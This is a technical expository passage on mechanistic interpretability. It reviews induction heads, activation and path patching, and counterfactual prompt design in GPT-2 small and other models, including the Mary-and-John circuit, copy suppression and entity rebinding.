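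The closest published result to this test comes from Wang and colleagues, whose path patching on the Mary-and-John sentences favoured K-composition. Their counterfactual sentences used unrelated names instead of exchanging the names already present, so the experiment was not strictly a predecessor swap.

### The heads in GPT-2 small

Running these experiments on GPT-2 small requires knowing which heads to patch. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) identifies five induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. The earlier Mary-and-John study, led by a different Wang, measured three kinds of attention on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact copy.

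| Role | Heads | Published evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token | 4.11, 2.2 | The two highest previous-token scores |
| Induction | 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2, 7.10 | The top five heads in the 2026 paper; 5.5 and 6.9 were also in the top five in 2022 |
| Weak induction | 5.8, 5.9 | Diffuse attention to the token after the earlier name in Mary-and-John sentences |
| Duplicate-token | 3.0, 0.1 | Among the three highest duplicate-token scores |

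The list of five induction heads is a convention, and a looser cut-off gives about two dozen in versions of this model. *Induction Mosaic* has heat maps of the induction score of every head in about 40 open models, which show how gradually the scores fall off. Readers who want to compute scores themselves can use TransformerLens' *Tutorials*, which include one demonstration that detects common kinds of head and another that runs activation patching.

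High attention scores don't show whether the heads copy. Wang and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the unembedding vector of the correct next token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the 20 that contributed most to that token's logit. So were many heads that aren't induction heads, including most of the name movers and their backups, while the negative name movers lowered the logit. Patching the outputs of all 144 heads should therefore identify heads outside the induction circuit as well, because later heads also affect which repeated token the model predicts.

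The connections between the listed heads are consistent with the two-head account. Wang applied the composition measure of Elhage and colleagues to all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers of GPT-2 small, testing three types of composition for each pair (28,512 possible connections). For each of the five induction heads, the strongest K-composition came from head 4.11. The measure is calculated from the weights alone, so it shows which connections are available but not how much the model uses them on a given prompt.

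Given these layer numbers, information about B should stay at B's position under the successor swap until the induction heads in layers 5 to 7 copy it to the last token. Under the predecessor swap, the relevant information starts at the first A's position. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 should move it to B's position by the end of layer 4, and its effect should reach the last token in layers 5 to 7. A map of residual-stream patching scores by layer and position should therefore show one jump for the successor swap and two for the predecessor swap.

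### Published interventions on these heads

Most published interventions on these heads remove them instead of patching between swapped prompts. Removing a head can show that the model's output depends on it, but it doesn't separate where the head attends from what it copies.

Wang fed GPT-2 small a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. To measure how much the model benefits from the repetition, Wang defined the induction gain as the average loss on the first block minus that on the second. Mean-ablating the five induction heads removed 60.8% of this gain, so the remaining 39.2% must come from other parts of the model.

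The same paper had grouped GPT-2 small's heads by how strongly they were connected to each other, and one group of 30 contained all five induction heads and head 4.11.

| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Share of induction gain destroyed |
| --- | --- |
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| The other 25 heads in their group | 72.9% |
| All 30 | 94.7% |
| Random sets of 30 heads | 2% to 3% |

Wang concludes that the other 25 heads hold redundant machinery that a search for single heads would miss. Redundancy can explain why so much induction survives the loss of the top five heads. It less clearly explains the 72.9%, because the 25 heads include 4.11. If 4.11 stops writing the previous token into the keys, the five induction heads lose their matches even if they are left intact. The first two percentages in the table add up to 133.7%, which is expected if removing either set breaks some of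 the same chains.

In the Mary-and-John study, Wang and colleagues kept the 26 heads of their circuit and mean-ablated everything else. When they also removed heads 4.11 and 2.2, the logit difference was 1.31. Restoring only 4.11 raised it to 2.28, and restoring only 2.2 raised it to 1.75. With 5.5, 6.9, 5.8 and 5.9 all removed, the difference was 0.97, and it rose to 2.12 with 5.5 restored or 1.46 with 6.9 restored. Each restored head can therefore recover some of the logit difference without the others in its group, and 4.11 and 5.5 seem to contribute more than 2.2 and 6.9.

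Ablating previous-token heads reduced induction accuracy to zero in two other models, but accuracy was already very low. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that Pythia 1B ranked the correct token first in 4.05% of artificial induction prompts, and in none after eight previous-token heads were ablated. Accuracy was 4.40% when a matched set of random heads was ablated instead. In OLMo 1B, accuracy fell from 1.00% to zero after nine previous-token heads were ablated, compared with 2.20% after random heads were ablated. Accuracy fell in both models, as K-composition predicts, but it could fall by only a few points, so a change in log-probability would have been more informative.

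A zero-ablation experiment on GPT-2 small produced a very different list of important heads. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) used sequences of four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, so that the right answer was the fourth word. The model got 99.5% right. The five heads whose removal did the most harm were 0.0, 0.7, 1.3, 11.0 and 0.10, none of which is on the list of induction heads. Removing one of these five lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. Removing a random head lowered it by an average of 0.029 nats.

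Huang also measured the effect of the same ablations on arithmetic questions, to test whether the five heads were specific to copying. The ablations harmed copying more than arithmetic, by 0.139 nats. About 8% of random sets of five heads matched that difference. In a larger repeat, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random sets matched it. Huang therefore does not claim that these heads compute induction.

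Removing a head in the first layers can do general damage, because much of the model uses the information it supplies. If an induction head is removed, several other induction heads can partly replace it. A relation swap should reduce the problem of general damage, because anything an early head does in the same way on both prompts cancels out. Some early heads would still appear in the results, since they may help represent which token is at B's position, and the successor swap changes that token.

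### When several heads share a role

The predictions of 0 and 1 assume one previous-token head and one induction head. If the effects of GPT-2 small's induction heads add, restoring one head's output recovers that head's share of the total. A head that contributes a quarter of the effect would score 0.25, and full recovery would require patching all the induction heads together.

Previous-token heads combine less simply, because their contributions pass through a softmax. Suppose the toy model's matching score of 5 comes from two previous-token heads, one contributing 3 and the other 2. In the predecessor swap, an experimenter restores the stronger head at both successor positions but not the weaker one. Position 2 then has a score of 3 from the restored head, and position 4 has a score of 2 from the other. The induction head gives B 64% of its attention and D 23%, which makes the patching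 score 0.71. Restoring only the weaker head gives 0.29. Because of the softmax, the patching scores split 71 to 29 even though the heads' contributions to the matching score split 60 to 40.

These numbers are invented, but the patching scores of heads 4.11 and 2.2 also don't measure what proportion of the previous-token information each head supplies.

Even correctly chosen heads may not reach the predicted scores, because induction heads can receive information along other routes. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the simplest query, key and value routes one at a time in a two-layer model, each route accounted for between 49% and 64% of what the induction heads contributed on ordinary web text. A score of 0.6 in GPT-2 small would not be very surprising where the toy model predicts 1, but it would be harder to reconcile with the algorithm where the toy model predicts 0.

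### Building matched prompts

*How to think about activation patching* makes the general point that any prompt activates many circuits at once, and that a counterfactual prompt differing only in the key detail controls for the circuits the two share. Most of the practical advice follows from this.

Patching requires prompts of equal length, which every swap gives if A, B, C and D are each a single token. If B is one token and D is three, the successor swap shifts everything between them by two positions, and the experimenter patches information about one word into another. Wang and colleagues therefore used only names, places and objects that are one token long, and Huang checked every word against the tokenizer. Leading spaces matter because GPT-2 may have a single token for a word after a space but split the same word at the start of a text.

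**Random words or natural text.** "Michael Jordan" is a worse choice than a random pair of words, because GPT-2 may predict "Jordan" after "Michael" even if the pair hasn't appeared earlier in the prompt. A fixed preference like this does little harm under the successor and predecessor swaps. The last token is "Michael" in every run, so the preference adds the same amount to each logit difference and cancels in the normalised score.

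The effect of common word pairs does not cancel under the final-token swap. In an invented example, the induction heads contribute +4 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and −4 on the counterfactual. Knowledge of common word pairs adds 3 when the last token is "Michael" and 1 when it is "Anna", so the clean difference is 7 and the counterfactual difference is −3. Restoring the induction heads on the counterfactual prompt gives 4 + 1 = 5, for a score of (5 + 3) / (7 + 3) = 0.8. The heads have recovered completely, and the missing 0.2 comes from the last token itself.

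Natural sentences are also useful because they test whether the circuit operates on the kind of text the model was trained on. It makes sense to start with random words, where the predictions are clearest, and then check which predictions also hold in natural sentences.

In the clean prompt, D is closer to the end than B. The successor swap reverses this order, but the predecessor swap does not. A head that simply favours recent tokens will therefore appear in the successor swap's results, even if it has nothing to do with induction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that including questions with the two items in the opposite order cancels this preference on average.

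For induction, applying the successor and predecessor swaps together gives "C D … A B … A", whose answer is B again. The resulting four prompts are the same ones used to show why a single attention head can't solve the task. For either answer, B and D each appear as often in the early pair as in the late pair.

The experimenter should average the logit differences before normalising them. Suppose the induction heads contribute 4 in favour of the right answer and a recency head adds 1 to the logit of the later token. With the successor swap, restoring the recency head gives a score of −2/6 ≈ −0.33 when the clean prompt is "A B … C D … A", and 2/10 = 0.2 when it is "C D … A B … A". These scores average to −0.07, whereas averaging the logit differences first gives a score of 0 because the two effects cancel.

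One pair of prompts is enough for a demonstration, but a general claim needs many pairs because individual words have peculiarities. Huang generated 200 sequences, chose the most important heads on 100 of them, and measured those heads' effects on the other 100. This prevents a head from looking important merely because it suited the prompts used to select it. The two halves agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.974 over all 144 heads.

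**Control heads.** A score for 5.5 is easier to interpret when compared with the scores of other heads in layer 5. Huang compared the selected heads with 1,000 random sets, and with another 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. The successor swap can also serve as a control for the predecessor swap on 4.11, since that head should have little effect under the successor swap and a large effect under the predecessor swap.

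**The point of intervention.** A control of this kind can reveal programming errors. GPT-2's code joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix, which mixes them. Changing a block of 64 numbers after this multiplication alters part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. Huang found this mistake, which would also ruin a patching experiment, in an existing program. Across the 144 heads, the results of the wrong and corrected versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

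### Four counterfactuals in a protein model

Experiments can also test how much the choice of counterfactual affects a circuit, and one of the more direct comparisons comes from biology. Proteins often contain the same stretch of amino acids twice, sometimes with small changes. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, use one copy to fill in a hidden amino acid in the other. The models contain induction heads that attend to the matching position in the other copy. Unlike GPT-2, these models can read in both directions.

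The counterfactual always left the copy with the hidden amino acid intact and altered the other one, from which the model would normally retrieve the answer. Pomerants and colleagues tried four kinds of alteration:

- replacing each amino acid with the one that most readily takes its place in evolution;
- replacing it with the least likely substitute;
- shuffling the amino acids in the segment;
- hiding them.

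They also altered a control segment at the same distance on the other side. Damaging the real copy reduced ESM-3's accuracy much more than damaging the control. The difference was largest for artificial sequences, apparently because natural proteins contain other clues the model can use. Changing only 20% of the segment had a smaller effect, while replacing half of it with unlikely substitutes had nearly the same effect as changing all of it.

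For each kind of counterfactual, the researchers then searched for the smallest set of attention heads and MLPs that preserved 85% of the model's performance. Replacing amino acids with similar ones gave the smallest circuits. The other methods mostly found the same components plus others, and a circuit found with one counterfactual worked about as well when tested with another. Shuffling recovered 83% of the individual neurons that similar replacements had identified.

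Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the counterfactual affects the size of the circuit more than it affects the mechanism the circuit reveals. It makes sense that similar replacements give small circuits, because components that respond to an amino acid's general chemistry receive nearly the same input in both runs, so their effects tend to cancel.

The successor and predecessor swaps shouldn't be expected to show this agreement. All four protein counterfactuals damage the whole source copy, including the token to be copied and the neighbours that help the model find it. A successor swap changes the token but leaves those neighbours intact at the relevant position. The study also measured the log-probability of the right amino acid, whereas a relation swap provides a specific wrong answer to compare with the right one.

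### Swaps in CircuitKIT

Software can now produce some counterfactuals automatically. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a library built on TransformerLens that finds circuits, tests them and uses them to modify models. Three of its methods for generating counterfactual prompts change the right answer:

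- An entity swap replaces a named person or place with another of the same type.
- A token swap replaces a word with another single-token word of the same part of speech.
- A role swap exchanges who does something with whom it is done to.

Only the role swap is a relation swap, because the other two introduce new words. CircuitKIT can also paraphrase a prompt or insert an irrelevant sentence, and neither change should alter the answer. Seth and colleagues intend these changes to test whether a circuit is robust, not to find the circuit.

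None of these methods produces a successor or predecessor swap directly, but users can supply templates that the library fills from the columns of a table. With columns for A, B, C and D, one template could define the clean prompt and another the swapped one. By default, the library discards pairs with unequal token counts. Before a search, it can check whether the answers are single tokens, whether the model usually answers correctly and whether the logit difference between the two prompts is large enough. It then grades the dataset green, yellow or red.

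Several of CircuitKIT's search methods estimate the effect of a patch from gradients, which is much faster than patching every connection separately. The basic version, edge attribution patching, scores the connection from component u to component v as

score(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u)ᵀ ∂L/∂x_v,

where x_u and x′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and counterfactual prompts, L is the metric, such as a logit difference, and the gradient is taken at v's clean input. If u has the same output on both prompts, its score is zero. This is why the previous-token head disappears under the successor swap, however much the model needs it.

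The formula can also miss a component whose output does change. In the toy model's predecessor swap, restoring the previous-token head at both successor positions changes the logit difference by 9.61, but the gradient at the clean input predicts only 1.27. At the clean input, the induction head already gives B 97% of its attention, so a small change to the keys hardly affects the attention pattern. The estimate applies that small slope to the full change in the previous-token head's output.

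CircuitKIT recommends a variant that averages the gradient over several points between the counterfactual and clean inputs. With five points, it gives an estimate of 9.54 for the toy model, very close to the true value. Pomerants and colleagues also used five steps in the protein study. Under the successor swap, both the basic method and the variant estimate the effect of the induction head's values exactly in the toy model, because the attention pattern stays fixed and the logits depend linearly on what the head copies. The basic method would therefore make the copying step look about seven and a half times as important as the previous-token step, although patching gives both a full score of 1 under the appropriate swap.

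## Swapping roles and relations in ordinary sentences

In a repeated sequence of random tokens, the correct next token is the one that followed the earlier copy of the last token. This rarely holds in ordinary sentences. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the earlier "to" is followed by "the". Literal induction would therefore favour "the", which is a possible continuation but doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found induction heads in the circuit that makes this choice, though the heads serve a different function there.

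### The circuit for Mary and John

A person could complete these sentences by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does much the same, and they found the heads responsible by working backwards from the logits with path patching. To test whether head h directly affects a later head, they first ran the sentence with h's output taken from a sentence about three unrelated people and all other heads frozen at their original values, and recorded the later head's input. They then ran the original sentence again, replacing only the later head's input with the recorded one, and measured the change in the logit difference.

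The three heads with the largest positive direct effect on the logits were 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, which are called name movers. When the researchers passed names through these heads' OV circuits, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then looked for the heads that affect the name movers' queries, and after that for the heads that affect the values of those heads.

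| Heads | Where they act | Where they mainly attend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token: 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" |
| Duplicate-token: 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 (weak) | Second "John" | First "John" |
| Induction: 5.5, 6.9, 5.8 (weak), 5.9 (weak) | Second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" |
| Name movers: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name movers: 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary", whose logit they lower |

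Eight backup name movers, which take over when the main ones fail, bring the total to 26. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, the person who gives the drink.

In ordinary induction, the induction heads' output at the second "John" would help predict "went". In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads move that output to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name movers attend less to the first "John".

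The S-inhibition heads mostly pick up a location. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads with values from sentences in which the repeated name had first appeared elsewhere. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they replaced the S-inhibition heads' own output. Values from sentences with different names in the same places had less than 8% of that effect. The induction heads therefore carry part of the relation between giver and receiver, as do the duplicate-token heads, but turning a location into a name takes two further groups of heads.

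How the heads encode the location is unclear. They seem to encode it relative to the second "John", because patching in values from sentences with a longer opening left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57 instead of 3.56. Elhage and colleagues had analysed the weights of induction heads in small models, but Wang and colleagues didn't do this for the heads here, so they couldn't say how the heads came to supply positions.

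### Separating names from positions

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John" wherever it occurs, or away from the position of the first "John". Either would produce the right answer in the original sentence. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues took the S-inhibition heads' output from sentences in which the name, the position or both had changed, and inserted it into runs on the original sentences. The examples below illustrate the six conditions. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in the original sentence.

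| Sentence that supplies the output | Place of the repeated name | Repeated name | Logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When Mary and John …, John gave | Same | Same | 3.55 |
| When Anna and Paul …, Paul gave | Same | Unrelated | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave | Same | Exchanged | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary …, John gave | Exchanged | Same | −0.99 |
| When Paul and Anna …, Paul gave | Exchanged | Unrelated | −1.96 |
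| When Mary and John …, Mary gave | Exchanged | Exchanged | −3.16 |

The numbers come close to a simple sum,

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t.

Here p is 1 if the place is the same and −1 if it is exchanged, and t is 1 for the same name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the exchanged one. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. Place has more than twice as much effect as the name.

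"When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the same right answer as the original sentence, since John is still the giver. But the S-inhibition output from this sentence makes the model prefer "John", because the output points to the location of the first "John", which holds "Mary" in the receiving sentence. The third sentence in the table makes Mary the giver, yet its output still leaves "Mary" ahead by 1.77. The heads evidently don't transmit an abstract role such as "giver". An experimenter who used only the last sentence, the ordinary relation swap in which Mary gives the drink, could easily conclude that they do, because the answer reverses.

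Wang and colleagues had to suspect these two kinds of information before they could test for them. Input swap graphs, a technique from 2023, reduce the guesswork. The model processes one sentence while a chosen head behaves as it would on another, and this is repeated for every ordered pair among about a hundred sentences. If the predictions hardly change, the graph links the two sentences. A tightly linked group suggests what the head represents, because its members should have that property in common. A hundred sentences require about 10,000 runs for each head.

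In the graph for name mover 9.9, the sentences group by the receiver's name. In the graph for its queries, they group by the order of the names. For S-inhibition heads, they group first by order and then by the repeated name, which agrees with the relative sizes of the two effects above. For 9.7, a weak backup name mover, they group by gender, which nobody had thought to look for. The weak induction head 5.9 shows no clear groups.

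However, a head may store different values for members of the same group. For example, if a model only reports whether a number is even, swapping 4 for 6 inside it doesn't change its output. The groups are therefore more informative if the experimenter compares all the predicted probabilities, not just those for two names.

### Does the circuit account for the whole model?

Wang and colleagues checked their circuit against three criteria, including faithfulness and minimality. A faithful circuit performs as well as the full model when everything outside the circuit is mean-ablated. Theirs had a logit difference 0.46 below the model's 3.56, or 87% of the model's performance. A minimal circuit has no unnecessary parts, and each of the 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value under a suitable test.

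Completeness is more demanding. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from both should leave them performing alike. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but a step-by-step search for the worst cases found sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Each of the four sets the paper lists includes at least one induction head and one previous-token head. Heads outside the circuit may be able to supply some of the same information, which would fit the redundancy that later ablations on random tokens revealed.

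Testing faithfulness alone would not have exposed the problem, because a reduced circuit of 13 heads, without the backup name movers, negative name movers or weak heads, matched the model about as well as the full circuit did. The reduced circuit was easily shown to be incomplete, but the step-by-step search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

The three-step procedure also predicts where GPT-2 will fail. If both names occur twice, crossing out repeated names leaves none. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. But the model still ranked the right name higher in more than three quarters of cases, which the three steps can't explain.

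### When both names repeat

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on such prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. One variant mentions Mary and John twice each, and the other adds a third mention of Mary. The procedure that the circuit supposedly implements should fail on both.

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
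| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| Mary twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| Mary three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The circuit still worked, and it did much better than the model it was meant to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation procedure. The original circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", since no other name repeats in the original sentences. On the new prompts, the ablation therefore removes what these heads compute at the second "Mary". The S-inhibition heads receive evidence that John is a repeated name but none that Mary is, so the experimenter's choice of what to ablate makes them suppress John every time.

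In the full model, which lacks this help, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the repeated names, whereas in the isolated circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary". Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend much more to "John" even in the full model, which may be why GPT-2 still ranks the right name higher in about 89% of the prompts with two Marys.

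Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits and found the same 26 heads. The circuit for two Marys needed only 10 connections from her second mention in addition to the original 110, and the circuit for three Marys needed another 10. These enlarged circuits reproduced a little under 80% of the model's logit difference. This result supports the list of heads more than the three-step description, because the same heads must do something subtler when both names repeat.

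The order of the names is part of the answer. With two Marys, the model's logit difference was 2.829 when Mary came first and 1.199 when John did. Previous-token head 2.2 responds to this order: at the token after a name, it gave the name about 0.57 of its attention if that name came first and about 0.27 if it came second. A head that looks one position back on random tokens can thus treat two names differently in ordinary text, and this difference feeds into the induction heads. Nainani and colleagues did not explain the rest of the mechanism.

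### Changing the relation asked about

The Mary-and-John circuit explains how GPT-2 chooses one name over another but not why it predicts a name at all, because anything that raises both names' logits equally leaves the logit difference unchanged. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) make this objection in *Summing Up the Facts* and study a task that shows both how the model predicts the right kind of answer and how it chooses a specific one. Their prompts name a subject and a relation, as in "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The subject suggests answers such as "Rome" and "Italy", while the relation suggests countries such as "Italy" and "Spain", so only "Italy" fits both.

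Their data consist of 106 prompts with 10 relations, and they mainly examined Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. To find out what part of the prompt a head draws on, they split its effect on the logits by the position it attends to. Leaving layer normalisation aside, position j contributes

Aⱼ W_U W_O W_V xⱼ,

where Aⱼ is the attention from the last token to position j. They called a head a subject head if its average contribution to the right answer from the subject's tokens was more than ten times that from the relation's tokens. A relation head has the opposite ratio, and mixed heads lie in between.

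Subject heads retrieve facts about the subject even when the prompt is about something else. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the logit for "basketball". Relation heads raise the logits for many answers of the right kind, such as countries or sports, without singling out the correct one. MLPs at the last token do much the same. Mixed heads read from both the subject's and the relation's tokens. They often raise the correct answer above the others even when they read from the relation's tokens, because earlier layers have already moved information about the subject there.

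The model adds these contributions together. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", its top three among the answers examined were "France", "Belgium" and "Paris". "Belgium" is the wrong country, and "Paris" is the city where the tower stands.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how this affects relation swaps. Suppose "Eiffel Tower" adds 2 to the logits of "Paris" and "France", "country" adds 2 to "France" and "Italy", and "city" adds 2 to "Paris" and "Rome". The subject or the relation alone leaves two answers tied. With "Eiffel Tower" and "country" in the prompt, "France" gets 4 and "Paris" gets 2. Replacing "country" with "city" reverses those totals.

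When the experimenter swaps "country" for "city" and patches between the two runs, the relation heads account for the entire change, with a normalised score of 1. The subject heads score 0 because their output is the same in both runs. If the experimenter instead keeps "country" and swaps the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, the subject heads score 1 and the relation heads score 0. Each swap reveals half of the mechanism and would make the other half look irrelevant.

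Chughtai and colleagues ran an experiment close to the second half of this example. They patched the top relation heads to test whether these depended on the subject, and average performance did not fall. Early results suggest that relation heads are less independent of the subject in larger models. The relation can also change how strongly the subject heads attend to the subject, so a real relation swap should give them a small nonzero score.

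Additive circuits of this kind work in one direction. A circuit that reads "Eiffel Tower" and promotes "France" as the output doesn't also read "France" and promote "Eiffel Tower". Chughtai and colleagues see this as a partial explanation of the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", though they describe their evidence for the link as indirect.

Induction heads have no established role here, because the answer doesn't appear earlier in the prompt. Chughtai and colleagues left out facts such as the Sydney Opera House being in Sydney, because they expected the model to rely mostly on induction for these. They found the same three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model. However, the tenfold threshold is arbitrary, and they didn't measure how much of the task each mechanism accounts for.

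### The prompt against the model's memory

Copying and factual recall can also compete within one prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The first statement changes which company the iPhone is related to. The model answers "Google" if it follows the prompt and "Apple" if it relies on what it learned in training. The 10,000 prompts came from a standard set of factual statements, limited to those the model normally completes correctly with a single token.

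GPT-2 small gave the stated answer a higher logit than the remembered one in 96% of cases. To find out why, Ortu and colleagues multiplied each component's output at the last token by the unembedding matrix and compared the effects on the two answers. Attention affected the logit difference more than the MLPs did. From layer 5 to layer 10 it favoured the stated answer, most strongly in layer 9, where it added about 1.4 to the difference. Only the attention in the last layer clearly favoured the remembered answer, by about 0.8.

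A few heads produced most of these effects. Heads 7.2 and 7.10 supplied 75% of layer 7's contribution to the stated answer, and heads 9.6 and 9.9 supplied 65% of layer 9's. Heads 7.2 and 7.10 are among the five GPT-2 heads that stand out on repeated random tokens, while 9.6 and 9.9 are name movers from the Mary-and-John circuit. So both induction heads and other copying heads carry the relation stated in the prompt.

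It is less certain that the induction heads connect "Google" with the iPhone. The last token is "by", and "Google" followed the earlier "by", so literal induction gives the stated answer without using the product's name. A prompt with two statements, such as "iPhone was developed by Google. Windows was developed by Sony. iPhone was developed by", would be a better test because the model would have to choose between two earlier copies of "by". Exchanging the companies in that prompt would also give a proper relation swap.

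Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers of the earlier circuit, opposed the stated answer most strongly, accounting for 33% and 37% of all the negative contributions in the network. Both attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, by 1.13 and 1.05 on average. This favoured "Apple", but the heads didn't retrieve it from "iPhone" or raise its logit.

Wang and colleagues had speculated that negative name movers help the model hedge, since a confident wrong prediction increases the loss sharply. Ortu and colleagues connect the two heads with a more general explanation from *Copy Suppression* (2023), in which McDougall and colleagues found that these heads counteract copying in GPT-2 small. On this account, the heads lower the logit of a token that occurred earlier in the prompt and that other heads are about to repeat. That would explain why they suppress both the correct answer "Mary"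 and the false answer "Google".

Two interventions support the importance of both heads here. Removing them reduced the share of remembered answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, while multiplying their attention to the stated answer by five raised it to 50%. In Pythia 6.9B, the same increase in attention for three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

Ortu and colleagues describe this as improving factual recall, but their test prompts always stated something false, so suppressing what the prompts stated could only help. The heads lower the logit of "Google", and "Apple" becomes the top prediction because other components have already given it a high logit. If the prompt had correctly said that Apple developed the iPhone, stronger copy suppression should lower the logit of "Apple" instead.

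Models of several sizes gave the remembered answer more often when the two answers had similar meanings, as measured by standard word vectors. Larger models tended to give the remembered answer more often overall.

### Exchanging the contents of boxes

In the examples so far, the experimenter makes the swap and the model is given only one version of the sentence. A prompt can also describe a swap that the model has to follow. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses prompts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. An instruction swaps the items in Box S and Box R, and the model is then asked what Box R contains. The right answer is the sock, but a head that copied what originally followed "Box R contains the" would give the rabbit.

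A model could update its record of all the boxes as soon as it reads the swap instruction, or it could leave the record alone and work out which box to consult only when the question comes. To test which happens, Oh and Demberg patched the residual stream between prompts with different boxes or objects. Information about the object moved from its first mention to the answer in the later layers, without passing through the box labels. Information about the boxes took effect mainly after the swap instruction, and patching the final colon, where the answer begins, had more effect than patching the end of the instruction. They conclude that the model mostly waits until the question, then looks up the swapped box's original contents.

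They next used path patching to find the attention heads involved in four instruction-tuned models. The accuracies below are for choosing the right object among the candidates, so random guessing among three would give about 0.33.

| Model | Heads in circuit | Full model | Circuit alone | Random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
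| Llama 3.2 3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

One group of heads in the Gemma 9B model points to the right place in the prompt. Oh and Demberg showed this by taking the heads' attention patterns from a second prompt and patching them into the original, without patching what the heads copy. The second prompt listed Box S first, with an egg in it, so the answer was in the first statement instead of the second. If the patterns carry a location, the patch should favour the original prompt's first object, the rabbit, and the logit of "rabbit" rose by 6.79. In a control prompt with different objects but the same locations, the logit of "egg" rose by only 0.26, as expected if the patterns select a place and don't carry the object itself.

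To explain how these heads recognise the right place, Oh and Demberg use Feng and Steinhardt's (2024) idea that a model marks each box and its object with a shared label, or binding ID. The first pair would have label 0, the second label 1, and so on, whatever the boxes and objects are called. The swap then only has to make the model search for label 1 when asked about Box R, which has label 0, without changing the objects.

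If a head finds the object by matching labels, changing the label in either its query or its keys should redirect its attention, and the effects should cancel out if both are changed. The researchers estimated each label by averaging queries and keys over many prompts, then changed a query or key from one label to another by adding the difference between the two. In Gemma 9B, changing the queries multiplied the ratio of attention on the new pair to attention on the old one by about 14 (e^2.66), and changing the keys multiplied it by about 8 (e^2.08). Changing both left the ratio close to its original value.

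Changing only the keys at the box labels moved attention but hardly changed the answer, while changing only the keys at the objects affected both. The heads may use the box labels to find the right pair, but the answer depends on attention reaching the object.

The larger Gemma model showed only a weak version of this pattern. In the two Llama models, changing the keys redirected attention, but changing the queries redirected it little or not at all, and the two changes didn't cancel out when combined. Binding information seems to matter in all four models, but simple matching between queries and keys describes only the 9B Gemma model well. Averaging may miss labels that the models don't represent as simple directions.

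Like induction heads, the pointer heads use information attached to an earlier token to decide where to attend. However, they match a label that depends on the swap rather than an identical token. Oh and Demberg define the groups by their effects in this task, not by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, so some of the same heads might also perform ordinary induction. This would be easy to check by measuring their induction scores.

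## Later tests of the two-head account, 2022 to 2026

In the simplest version of the two-head account, each input to an induction head carries information about only one token. On "A B … A", the query at the second A contains only the current token, the key at B contains only the previous token, which a single previous-token head has put there, and the value at B contains only B. Ablating or patching a whole head can't test this, because neither separates the information the head uses from everything else in the residual stream. From late 2022 researchers had tests that could, and the simple version did poorly on them.

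### Scrubbing whatever the hypothesis leaves out

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research published in December 2022, tests an explanation of a model's behavior. The explanation lists the routes by which relevant information reaches the output. The experimenter replaces the information arriving by all other routes with information from a randomly chosen text. If the list is complete, the model should predict as well as before.

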